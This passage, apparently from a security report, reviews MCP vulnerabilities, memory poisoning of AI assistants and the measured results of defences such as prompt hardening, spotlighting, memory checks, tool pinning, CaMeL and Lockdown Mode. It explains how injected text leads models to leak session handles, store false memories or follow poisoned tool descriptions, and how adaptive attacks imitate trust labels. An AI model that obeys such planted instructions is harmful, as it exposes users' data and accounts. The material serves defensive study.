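A list of permitted commands would also give limited protection. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, already had one, and OX bypassed it in a single step because a program on the list could run other commands. OX takes this as evidence that developers cannot solve the problem with their own filters. But an official list would have the same weakness if it included such programs, which people often use to start MCP servers. Developers could prevent this by fixing each complete command in advance, but users could then no longer add servers of their choice.

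OX's best reply is that Anthropic's point about permission does not apply to most of these cases. On Letta or LangFlow, the attacker supplies the command directly, so there is no user to ask. Windsurf had a user to ask but did not show them what would change in the settings file. OX also argues that most developers are not security engineers and that one change to the official software development kits would reach all of them. Its list of ten affected products supports this, since it marked only three as patched.

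Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* quotes Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University, who sided with OX and called the gap shocking.

OX also proposed, more modestly, that developers should have to switch on a setting with an alarming name before a kit could run arbitrary commands. This would not protect a developer who switched it on without thinking, and existing programs would need updating. But it would warn developers who had never considered where the command came from, and the kit would not have to tell good commands from bad ones. Anthropic's strongest arguments are against a list of commands and do not really address this proposal.

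### Users of hosted assistants

This dispute mostly doesn't concern people who use ChatGPT or Claude in a browser, because they connect to servers over the internet and the assistant does not start programs on their computers. The applications that OX names as vulnerable on a user's own machine (Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) are all coding tools. Anthropic's Git server also runs locally. Claude Desktop can start local servers too, so its users have more reason to be careful than people who use Claude on the web.

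Hosted assistants can still be exposed through the services a user connects to them. If one of those services runs on vulnerable software, an attacker who takes it over could read the data it holds about the user or send hostile text back to the assistant. The user could not see this from the chat.

### Who decides what MCP requires

For a hosted assistant, the rules for remote servers matter more than stdio, and many of those rules changed on July 28, 2026. OX addressed its complaint to Anthropic and described it as MCP's maintainer, although Anthropic had already handed the standard to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Contributors submit written proposals, and each proposal needs a sponsor.

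*Key Changes* (2026), Model Context Protocol's list of what the July revision altered, includes no limit on the commands that stdio can start. The revision adds a policy that features stay available for at least twelve months after the project marks them for removal. This gives developers time to adapt, but it keeps risky features in use for longer. One is sampling, which lets a server request a response from the user's model. The project now advises against sampling, but it will work until at least mid-2027.

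The revision does limit when a server can ask for the user's input or the model's help. It can now do so only while answering a request from the client, whereas previously it could do so at any time over an open connection. Akamai, an internet security company, counts the end of unsolicited server prompts among the revision's main security gains.

### Sessions become handles

Before July, a client and server first exchanged messages, and the server could then issue a session ID for the client to include in later requests. According to the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now contains everything the server needs to process it. Any of a company's machines can therefore answer any request, which makes large services easier to run.

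An attacker can no longer steal a protocol session ID from a server that uses only the new version. This matters because some developers had misused these IDs. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training guide for security testers, warns that a server may trust a session ID as proof of who the user is.

But some servers still need to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The new method uses a handle, a short identifier that the server returns in a tool's result. The model passes the handle as an input in its next tool call.

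A handle is therefore text in the model's context, whereas a session ID normally was not. A hidden instruction on a web page could lead the model to reveal the handle, and if the server does not check who is asking, an attacker could then use it to open the victim's cart. The instruction could also make the model use the attacker's handle, so that the victim's information ends up in the attacker's cart. The project presents the handle's visibility as an advantage because the model can pass handles between tools.

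### What a token can and cannot prevent

The revision also tightens the use of OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user signs in with an authorization server, which issues the client an access token, and the client sends the token with each request to the MCP server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject any token not issued for them and forbids them from passing a client's token to another service. A malicious server that receives a token issued for it should therefore be unable to use that token on the user's mail server.

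Another rule guards against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server tricks the client into handing over a sign-in code issued by a legitimate one. The client must now compare the issuer named in the sign-in response with the one it expected. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends that authorization servers name themselves in the response. If the name is missing and the server has not declared that it provides one, the client may proceed without this check. The project expects to require the name in a future version.

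These checks do not stop an attack that uses the right token. Every request in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration would have passed them. OAuth can show whose account a request comes from, but not whether the user or a stranger's text prompted it. The revision also does not check tool descriptions for hidden instructions, so tool poisoning still works.

OAuth could reduce the damage from an injection if the token allowed very little. The specification recommends that clients request only the permissions they need and ask for more later. Each time they ask, they are supposed to include all their earlier permissions so that they don't lose them. An assistant that starts with permission to read files and later needs to edit one may therefore keep both permissions, and an injection could use either.

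Companies can also approve a connector once for all their staff. It then connects the first time an employee logs in, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An administrator therefore chooses the server, and may be better placed to judge it. But employees may then have connectors they never chose and don't think about when they open an unfamiliar document.

### Web pages inside the conversation

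The MCP Apps extension lets a server display an interactive page, such as a form or chart, inside the chat. Claude supported it before the July revision made it part of a formal system of extensions. The assistant application shows the page in a sandboxed frame, which is meant to keep the page's code away from the rest of the application.

Websites have long had to guard against attackers who hide scripts in comments or profiles, where they run when someone else views them. MCP Apps could bring this problem into chat assistants. If a project-management server displayed an attacker's comment without removing the script, the script could run inside the server's page.

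The design includes two protections besides the frame. Servers declare their page templates in advance, so the application can review them before showing anything. According to PPC Land, actions the user takes on the page go through the same consent process as tool calls. The review is less useful against a stored script, because the script could arrive later with the data that fills the template. The consent process may limit what the script can do, but it cannot stop the script from displaying a convincing fake password form.

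### Does the revision move the burden to developers?

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and endpoints (the servers and the applications that connect to them). The security companies Akamai and Backslash Security had made similar arguments before the final release.

The table compares this claim with the project's own documents. In these documents, "must" marks a requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for good reason.

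| Duty | Who has it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Use authorization at all | Server and client | Optional |
| Reject tokens issued for other services | Server using authorization | Must |
| Compare the issuer with the expected one | Client | Must, if the response names an issuer |
| Name the issuer in the response | Authorization server | Should |
| Not treat a handle as proof of identity | Server | Must |
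| Tie each handle to its user | Server | Should |
| Make handles hard to guess | Server | Should |

The table supports Kale's position on handles. The rules for handles are in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers, and nothing in the protocol itself connects a handle to a user. Backslash Security makes the same point. A developer who never reads the guide could easily write a server that opens any cart for anyone who has its number.

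But the guide forbids servers from treating a handle as a credential, so Kale goes too far in calling a stolen handle a valid one. A stolen handle works as a credential only on a server that breaks this rule, just as a stolen session ID worked only on servers that made the mistake PortSwigger describes.

Earlier practice also weakens the claim that enforcement has moved. Nwodo and Garg (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, point out that the session was not necessarily the source of identity or authorization before the revision. Developers already had to check who was making each request. The revision removes one identifier they might have wrongly relied on and introduces another that more people can read. It also requires clients to perform additional checks on tokens, which is hard to describe as the protocol giving up control.

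Kale has a stronger case that the work falls to developers. When the specification says "must", developers still have to write the code that performs the check. Authorization is also optional, so a server with no login can still comply with MCP. Kale cites a scan by Censys, a company that maps the internet, which found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet in late April. The count does not show how many of them lacked a login.

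### Five organisations with the same flaw

By October 2026 there was some evidence of how well developers manage these duties. In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found the same type of flaw in MCP servers from five unrelated organisations, and that all five had fixed it.

The flaw is called server-side request forgery. Some tools take a web address from the model and fetch its contents. If the server does not check the address, an attacker who influences the model can make the server request data from an internal system that outsiders cannot reach, such as a company's private database or a service that gives out passwords for its cloud account. The response may come back to the assistant as an ordinary tool result. The attack usually harms the organisation that runs the server more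 than the person using the assistant, though that person's data may be on the internal system.

In the best-documented case, Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases did not check the destination of its requests or restrict redirects, which can forward a request from a harmless address to an internal one. A public advisory rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. Google's fix lets operators list the addresses the server may and may not contact.

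A JPMorgan Chase server had two tools for fetching documentation. One accepted only approved websites, but the other fetched any address it received. The team had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the team's changes seem to have introduced the flaw. The other three fixes were at the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Most of these details come from Mohiuddin's own account.

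Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no code in common would make this mistake, and he considers the prediction confirmed. The five cases show that well-resourced organisations can miss a standard web security check. They cannot show how common the mistake is, because he was looking for it and there is no count of the servers he examined without finding it. All five organisations fixed the flaw once he reported it, which is an argument for leaving security to developers. He says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have unresolved problems.

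Developers who do write a check can get it wrong. MCPHub, a program for managing several MCP servers, blocked private addresses but missed some alternative ways of writing them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-79749*. The project's security guide warns developers not to write this kind of check themselves for that reason. The consequences can also be more serious than a leaked document. TROOPERS's *Breaking the Control Plane* describes an attack on a widely used server for Atlassian's workplace software that started with a forged request and let the attacker run code without logging in.

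*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body in June, claims that MCP defines no binding security requirements. Syed is Mohiuddin's other name. The July documents contradict his claim on tokens and sign-in, for which they set many binding requirements. But he has found a gap on request forgery. The guide's section on it covers addresses that clients and authorization servers fetch while setting up a login, but not addresses in a tool's inputs, where he found the flaw at Google and JPMorgan. The project could extend its existing advice on private addresses to those inputs without changing the protocol, but developers would still have to follow that advice.

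## Defences and how they have held up

Even if developers fix every flaw in their servers, models will still read text written by strangers. Defences can act when the model reads that text, when the assistant saves or retrieves a memory, or when the assistant connects to a tool and uses it. Other measures limit what the attacker gains if an injection succeeds.

### Warning the model about documents

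The easiest defence to add is a warning in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four such warnings against their sleeper attack. Without a defence, the attack had planted 64% to nearly 100% of the false preferences and beliefs when the model wrote its own memories.

- Prompt hardening adds a short passage to the end of the system prompt. It instructs the model to treat commands in uploaded files as data, and not to update memory from a document unless the user confirms the information.
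- Optimised hardening replaces that passage with one written by an automated search.
- Marking, also called spotlighting, puts labels around the document to show that it is untrusted, followed by a reminder not to save memories from it.
- The combined defence uses basic hardening and marking together.

The automated search uses a program called GEPA, which tests a passage on a mix of hostile documents and genuine requests to remember something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviews the mistakes and proposes a revision. GEPA keeps versions that do well on different cases and can merge them.

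The best defensive passage from the first stage of the search handled about 22 of 24 test cases correctly, but only 6 of 24 when the researchers switched to their stronger main attack. After a second stage, the best passage handled all 24.

Pulipaka and colleagues then reran their attack-writing program with each defence in place, so that it could reword failed attempts based on why they had failed. Against marking, the program learned to imitate the labels, which made the end of the untrusted text harder for the model to identify.

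The table shows how often each model stored a false preference or belief, before and after the attack adapted.

| Model | Hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Hardening and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
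| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% for optimised hardening on DeepSeek after adaptation, but its main table and appendix both give 25.2%.)

Basic hardening stopped the attack on Gemini but did almost nothing for the two GPT models. Optimised hardening worked very well against the original attack but failed badly on Kimi against an adapted one. The researchers had developed the hardening passage using an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, which still saved a memory in 38% of a separate set of adapted attacks. The failure on Kimi therefore can't be explained only by the passage having been developed on a different model.

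No defence worked well on all six models, but a company only has to protect the models it uses. Marking alone kept the attack success rate below 5% on Kimi, and optimised hardening kept it below 3% on GPT-5.4. On DeepSeek, even the best defence left the rate at about one in four after adaptation. The pattern was similar for memories meant to cause harmful actions, although optimised hardening held up better on DeepSeek, where the rate rose only from zero to 4.0%.

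An attacker who practised on the target itself might do better than these results suggest. The program adapted its wording on a smaller practice model, and the new wording sometimes did worse than the old, as it did against marking on DeepSeek. The tests also covered only assistants whose own model writes to memory, so they do not show how well these defences work with a separate memory manager.

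#### What the warnings cost

Pulipaka and colleagues checked whether the two hardening defences stopped assistants from saving genuine memories. Across 840 direct requests to remember something, the models used the memory tool in all but one. What they saved matched the request 95.1% of the time, and most of the mismatches left out background details. The researchers did not report the match rate without a defence, so it's unclear whether hardening caused any of the mismatches.

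The main drawback of optimised hardening may be that it stops the assistant from saving details unprompted, which this test does not measure. The final passage allows the model to save something only when the user's typed message explicitly asks it to. ChatGPT's original memory could save a detail without being asked, such as a toddler's love of jellyfish. A company could relax the rule for what users type while keeping it for documents, but Pulipaka and colleagues did not test that version.

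The optimised passage also tells the model not to mention an injection it finds. This makes the conversation smoother, but the user doesn't learn that the document was malicious, so they might open it again in an assistant with weaker protection.

### Scanning text before the assistant reads it

A scanner checks a document before the assistant's model sees it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five open models as scanners, on both detecting whether a document contained an injection and locating where it began and ended. A scanner that can locate the injection exactly can remove it and keep the rest of the document. Otherwise, the user may lose the whole file.

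Google's Gemma-4-26B detected at least 99.9% of the attacks and located about 96–98% of them, depending on the document set. None of the scanners flagged a harmless document. The two smallest models detected only 68–88% of attacks and located 34–60%, so models that small may not be good enough as scanners.

But the researchers tested the scanners with 20 fixed templates rather than the stronger attack they had used against the prompt defences. Many of the templates contained well-known signs of an attack, such as fake tool calls or commands to ignore earlier instructions. These scores therefore don't show that scanning works better than hardening.

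Researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models as they processed documents. The classifiers could usually distinguish hostile documents from harmless ones, even with only 125 documents to learn from. The best classifier for each model scored about 0.95 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A company could use this method on its own model without asking the model for a judgement that hostile text might influence. However, the test included no attacks designed to evade the classifiers.

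#### What injection detectors miss

Some false memories contain nothing that looks like an injection. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences on MPBench. Its explicit attacks use commands or repetition, and its disguised attacks use false facts, invented records of past tasks or tasks designed to become skills. The table shows how often each defence detected the attacks and how often it flagged harmless text.

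| Defence | All attacks | Harmless text flagged | Explicit attacks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
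| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, did best but missed almost a third of the attacks. CommandSans caught about half and had a 45% false-alarm rate. A user who received 200 harmless emails a week would get 90 false alarms from CommandSans and two from PromptArmor.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a plausible false fact looks the same as a real one when the detector reads it. Their results mostly support this, since no detector caught even half of the disguised attacks. But retraining raised PIGuard's detection of those attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, so its original training data was part of the problem.

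A detector could judge a suspicious claim better if its input included what the assistant was about to do with the claim. A web page that describes it as normal to enter a password at an unfamiliar address may just be badly written, but an assistant should have a good reason to save that advice as a fact. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking memories when the assistant saves them.

### Checks on what the assistant saves and retrieves

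Gao and colleagues compared defences at different stages of the memory process, averaging the results over ten models. Some defences examine a new entry before saving it. One is a consistency check that looks for safety problems and conflicts, and another asks a language model to judge the entry. Other defences work at retrieval, giving less weight to memories from unreliable sources.

The table shows how often false memories produced the attacker's intended answer. It also gives the models' accuracy when there was no false memory, to show how much each defence reduced it.

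| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Overall | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% | 94.40% |
| Less weight for unreliable sources | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% | 93.98% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 43.39% | 94.02% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% | 92.98% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% | 93.71% |
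| Language model as judge before saving | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% | 93.81% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.7% | 93.77% |

The consistency check worked well on direct false memories, where a single entry contains the whole claim. It was much less effective when the attacker split the claim between entries or made it depend on a future occasion. Checking one entry at a time makes it hard to detect that three harmless statements will be misleading together.

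Giving less weight to unreliable sources had almost the opposite effect, reducing the success of split memories by two-thirds but barely affecting direct ones. A split attack usually needs the assistant to retrieve every piece, so the defence may only have to exclude one. A lower ranking may not exclude a direct memory when it is the only entry about the subject.

The strongest defence combined weighting by source, checks before saving and the filter for unusual entries. It reduced the overall rate at which false memories worked from 62.55% to 10.7%, with little loss of accuracy. However, Gao and colleagues, unlike Pulipaka and colleagues, did not let their attacks adapt to the defences.

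Another filter, which rejected text that a language model rated as improbable, reduced accuracy more in its standard form. Accuracy without an attack fell to 61.28%, and 58.64% of false memories still worked. A version that the researchers adjusted for their tests had 93.15% accuracy and a 30.47% attack success rate.

#### Scoring a memory by its source

Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry for assistants that handle email and calendars. Without it, their attack got false memories into five kinds of agent about 98% of the time. AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each possible memory from 0 to 1 for its future usefulness *u*, the reliability of its information *r*, its type *t* and its origin *o*. Ordinary software then calculates

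*U = 0.6u + 0.4r*

*V = t × (1 − o)*

and saves the memory only if its overall usefulness *U* is above 0.4 and its vulnerability *V* is below 0.6.

Instructions score 1.0 for type, and email from an untrusted sender scores 0.2 for origin. An instruction in such an email therefore has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so AM-Sentry rejects it. The same instruction from the user has a vulnerability of zero because the user's statements score 1.0 for origin.

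The formula handles false facts less well. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. Contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so its vulnerability when it comes from an untrusted sender is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential but completely unreliable, its overall usefulness is still 0.6. With these scores, AM-Sentry would save the false address unless the model classified the email as an instruction.

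The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any memory that the model flags as something that could make the agent behave harmfully. A second model checks for signs that hostile text has influenced the first. This level is better suited to catching the false address, but a genuine change of address also redirects future mail, so the models have to distinguish the two.

AM-Sentry can also screen memories at retrieval. It removes entries that are irrelevant to the question, contradict trusted information, or contain claims from an untrusted source that the assistant can't verify, along with any instructions that don't come from a trusted source. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduced the success of their attack with little loss of usefulness. Much of the protection still depends on a language model judging text that the attacker may have written.

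### Provenance, confirmation and expiry

Scoring a memory by its source works only if the assistant records that source. A provenance record might show that an entry came from a particular PDF on 3 March, rather than from something the user typed. The assistant could then exclude the entry when deciding where to send a file. If the PDF later turned out to be malicious, the company or the user could find every memory that came from it.

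Provenance is harder to record when an assistant combines several sources into a summary. If it merges a user's travel plans with a claim from a stranger's email, marking the summary as the user's own information would hide the risk. It is safer to give the summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but one email could then lower the trust level of an otherwise accurate summary. Provenance also can't show whether a claim is true, since an attacker may have taken over a trusted colleague's account and strangers can send accurate information.

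Asking the user to confirm each new memory could catch some false memories that look ordinary to a detector, because most people know whether they have diabetes, prefer a certain brand or want copies of their files sent somewhere. The request needs to show the memory's exact text and source. It should also use a button outside the conversation, since Rehberger's Gemini attack made the user's "yes" to an unrelated question count as permission.

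Asking users to confirm each memory would interrupt them often if an assistant saved many details, and they might start accepting entries without reading them. It also works poorly with ChatGPT's summary, which is continually rewritten. A company could ask for confirmation only when a memory came from outside text or could affect money, messages or files.

Expiry deletes a memory after a set time unless the user or assistant renews it. Suppose a user has the same 5% chance every week of asking a question that would activate a false memory. The memory would have a 93% chance of being activated within a year, but only a 19% chance if it expired after four weeks. Expiry would help against memories about subjects that rarely come up. It would help much less against SpAIware, which acted on every message, or an instruction attached to a monthly report.

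Deleting memories on a schedule could lose its benefit if each use extended a memory's life, because a false memory would last as long as the assistant kept using it. Deleting everything on schedule would also remove useful information, such as an allergy or a long-term project. An assistant could keep facts the user has confirmed and delete the others sooner.

There is little direct evidence for these three measures. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test user review, deletion or editing based on provenance, and Gao and colleagues leave the gradual expiry of memories to future work. Gao and colleagues did test weighting by source, which on its own reduced the overall attack success rate by only about ten percentage points.

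### Memory controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users view and delete memories, which can end an attack once the user recognises a false memory. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting the conversation that the memory came from may not be enough, so a user clearing up after an attack has to check both conversations and memories.

ChatGPT's temporary chats offer better protection against memory poisoning, since a user can open an unfamiliar document in one without risking a false memory that carries over to later chats. But the user has to suspect the document beforehand, and a temporary chat alone does not stop an injection from affecting the current conversation.

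Companies also include instructions about memory in their system prompts. Pulipaka and colleagues examined publicly circulated copies of these prompts and found that Claude's contained a warning that stored memories could be malicious and an instruction to ignore suspicious ones. ChatGPT's instructions focused on leaving out trivial or sensitive information, and Gemini's had few protections against manipulation. Despite the warning in its prompt, Claude used 69% of the false preferences and beliefs it retrieved for a related question, perhaps because they did not look suspicious.

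### Checking a tool before it runs

A tool's description may change after a user approves it. A client can detect this by pinning the description. When the user approves the tool, the client stores a hash of the description, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. Each time the server sends its tool list, the client recalculates the hash and prompts the user to approve the tool again if it differs.

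Pinning would have caught the changed description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. It does not catch a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, such as the one for the calculator that collected private files. The hash must also cover the tool's name, parameter explanations and default values, because an attacker can hide instructions there too. The main drawback is that honest developers also revise their descriptions, and users who see frequent warnings may approve the changes automatically.

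Bhatt and colleagues' ETDI proposal lets clients verify who published a tool. The publisher signs each version of the tool's definition with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. A stranger who copies a well-known tool's name and description can't produce its publisher's signature. A changed definition needs a new version and fresh approval, which also guards against rug pulls. ETDI combines this with OAuth and explicit permissions so that a tool can't gain more access than the user agreed to.

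But a criminal can sign a poisoned tool description too, and a trusted company may sign one that an employee or intruder has altered. Both publishers and clients must also support signing, so a user with both signed and unsigned tools would be only partly protected.

Scanners can look for hostile tool descriptions before anyone approves them, but they work best on obvious attacks. MCP-ITP generated poisoned descriptions automatically, and more than two-thirds of them got past the best scanner it tested. An allow-list restricts users to servers an administrator has chosen. This would block most of the fake servers criminals have published, but someone has to review every server and keep the list current.

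The table shows what these measures can do about different attacks.

| Defence | Hostile description from the start | Description changed after approval | Hostile code behind a normal description | Hostile text in a tool's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | No | Yes | No | No |
| Signed and versioned definition | Only if the attacker is impersonating a publisher | Yes, if every change requires approval | No | No |
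| Description scanner | Sometimes | Sometimes, if it scans again | No | No |
| Allow-list | If the reviewer recognises it | Only with further checks | If the reviewer rejects the server | No |

The GitHub attack falls in the last column. The assistant read a malicious issue through an official server, which every measure in the table could have correctly approved. The copied Postmark server falls in the second-to-last column. A signed definition would not have revealed its hostile code, but requiring Postmark's own signed server could have kept the copy out.

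### Checking each tool call

An assistant can ask the user to approve each tool call before it runs. This can stop an attack from any source if the user can see what is wrong with the call. For instance, the user may see a changed email recipient but will not see a blind copy that the server secretly adds.

How well approval prompts work depends heavily on interface design, as the WhatsApp demonstration showed with Cursor's approval window. A better window would show every input in full, identify familiar contacts by name, warn about new recipients and reveal invisible characters. Even then, a user who handles dozens of harmless requests may choose "Always Allow". Reserving approval for actions such as sending, deleting or publishing would reduce interruptions, but the software would also have to control what the assistant can do without approval.

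Software can enforce some limits without human approval. Companies often put a gateway between assistants and MCP servers, where it can reject calls that break a policy. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) describes a gateway tool that rejects calls that would use too many resources, such as a request for an enormous number of images.

A policy that covers many servers is difficult to write because developers give the same input different names. One server might call the maximum number of results "limit" and another "count". AEGIS uses a language model to translate these names into a shared vocabulary before the tools go into service, then checks each call against fixed rules. The vocabulary comes from a study of 56 servers, which also collected 937 tool definitions from them.

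AEGIS does not defend against poisoned descriptions or data theft, but a similar policy could restrict who receives email or which repositories an assistant can open. Clever wording would not help an attacker get past a fixed limit, because the check does not rely on recognising an injection. The protection still depends on someone choosing sensible limits and covering every relevant tool. AEGIS's policy does not cover calls to tools the system has not yet analysed.

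### The Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025. It holds that an AI agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property is broader because deleting a file or changing a calendar counts even if no private data leaves the account.

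An assistant could therefore read unfamiliar websites and send messages if it had no access to private information, or read private mail and unfamiliar websites if it could not send or change anything. An assistant that read a mailbox and replied automatically would see private information, read text from strangers and send messages, so it would need supervision. That brings back the problems with approval windows.

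As with Willison's conditions, memory can combine these properties across sessions that each appear to have only two of them. To apply the rule safely, a developer has to count a memory from an outside source as untrusted input, which is possible only if the assistant has recorded where the memory came from.

Some attacks can work with only two properties, as with the email that led Gemini to give a user false bank details. The rule limits what the assistant can do, but the user may still act on a false answer.

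### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, tries to stop untrusted text from choosing the assistant's actions. It separates control, meaning the steps the assistant will take, from the data used in those steps. Suppose the user asks it to find a plumber's invoice and put the payment date in a calendar:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that searches for the invoice, extracts the date and creates a calendar entry.
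2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of information came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against security rules. A rule might allow the date to go into the user's own calendar but not into an email to a stranger.

A hostile instruction in the invoice can make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step that searches the rest of the mailbox. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the second model has no tools to carry it out. Parameterised queries give databases a similar separation, which David C said language models lack. CaMeL puts the separation in the software around the models instead of trying to create it inside one.

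CaMeL makes assistants less useful and creates more work for developers. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks, it completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the security rules, and users may have to approve legitimate exceptions. Requests such as "do whatever this email asks" are particularly difficult because the plan has to come from the email.

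CaMeL's separation of plan from data does not automatically cover persistent memory or tool descriptions. If the planning model receives the user's saved memories, a false one could influence the plan as though it were trusted. The planning model also has to know which tools it can use, so it could read a poisoned description. The security rules might still block a harmful call, but the separation would have failed. A system that uses both memory and tool descriptions would need to treat them as untrusted until something other than the model had checked them.

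### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI chose a simpler restriction for Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting it announced in February 2026 for people and organisations at higher risk of attack. According to OpenAI, the setting limits how ChatGPT can interact with outside systems, to reduce the risk of an injection stealing data. For example, browsing uses cached copies of web pages, so ChatGPT sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, which an attacker could otherwise use to collect stolen data.

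The restrictions don't depend on the model recognising a hostile instruction, but they make ChatGPT less useful because cached pages may be out of date and some features are unavailable. OpenAI did not intend the setting for most users. An organisation that needs a connector has to decide which apps and actions to allow, and a permitted action may still let an attacker send data out.

Even this approach depends on finding every route by which data can leave. Check Point found a gap that let data out of ChatGPT while Lockdown Mode was on, though it had been patched by November 2026. Lockdown Mode also does little against attacks that don't send data out. A false memory can do harm by changing a medical recommendation or making ChatGPT favour a particular company.
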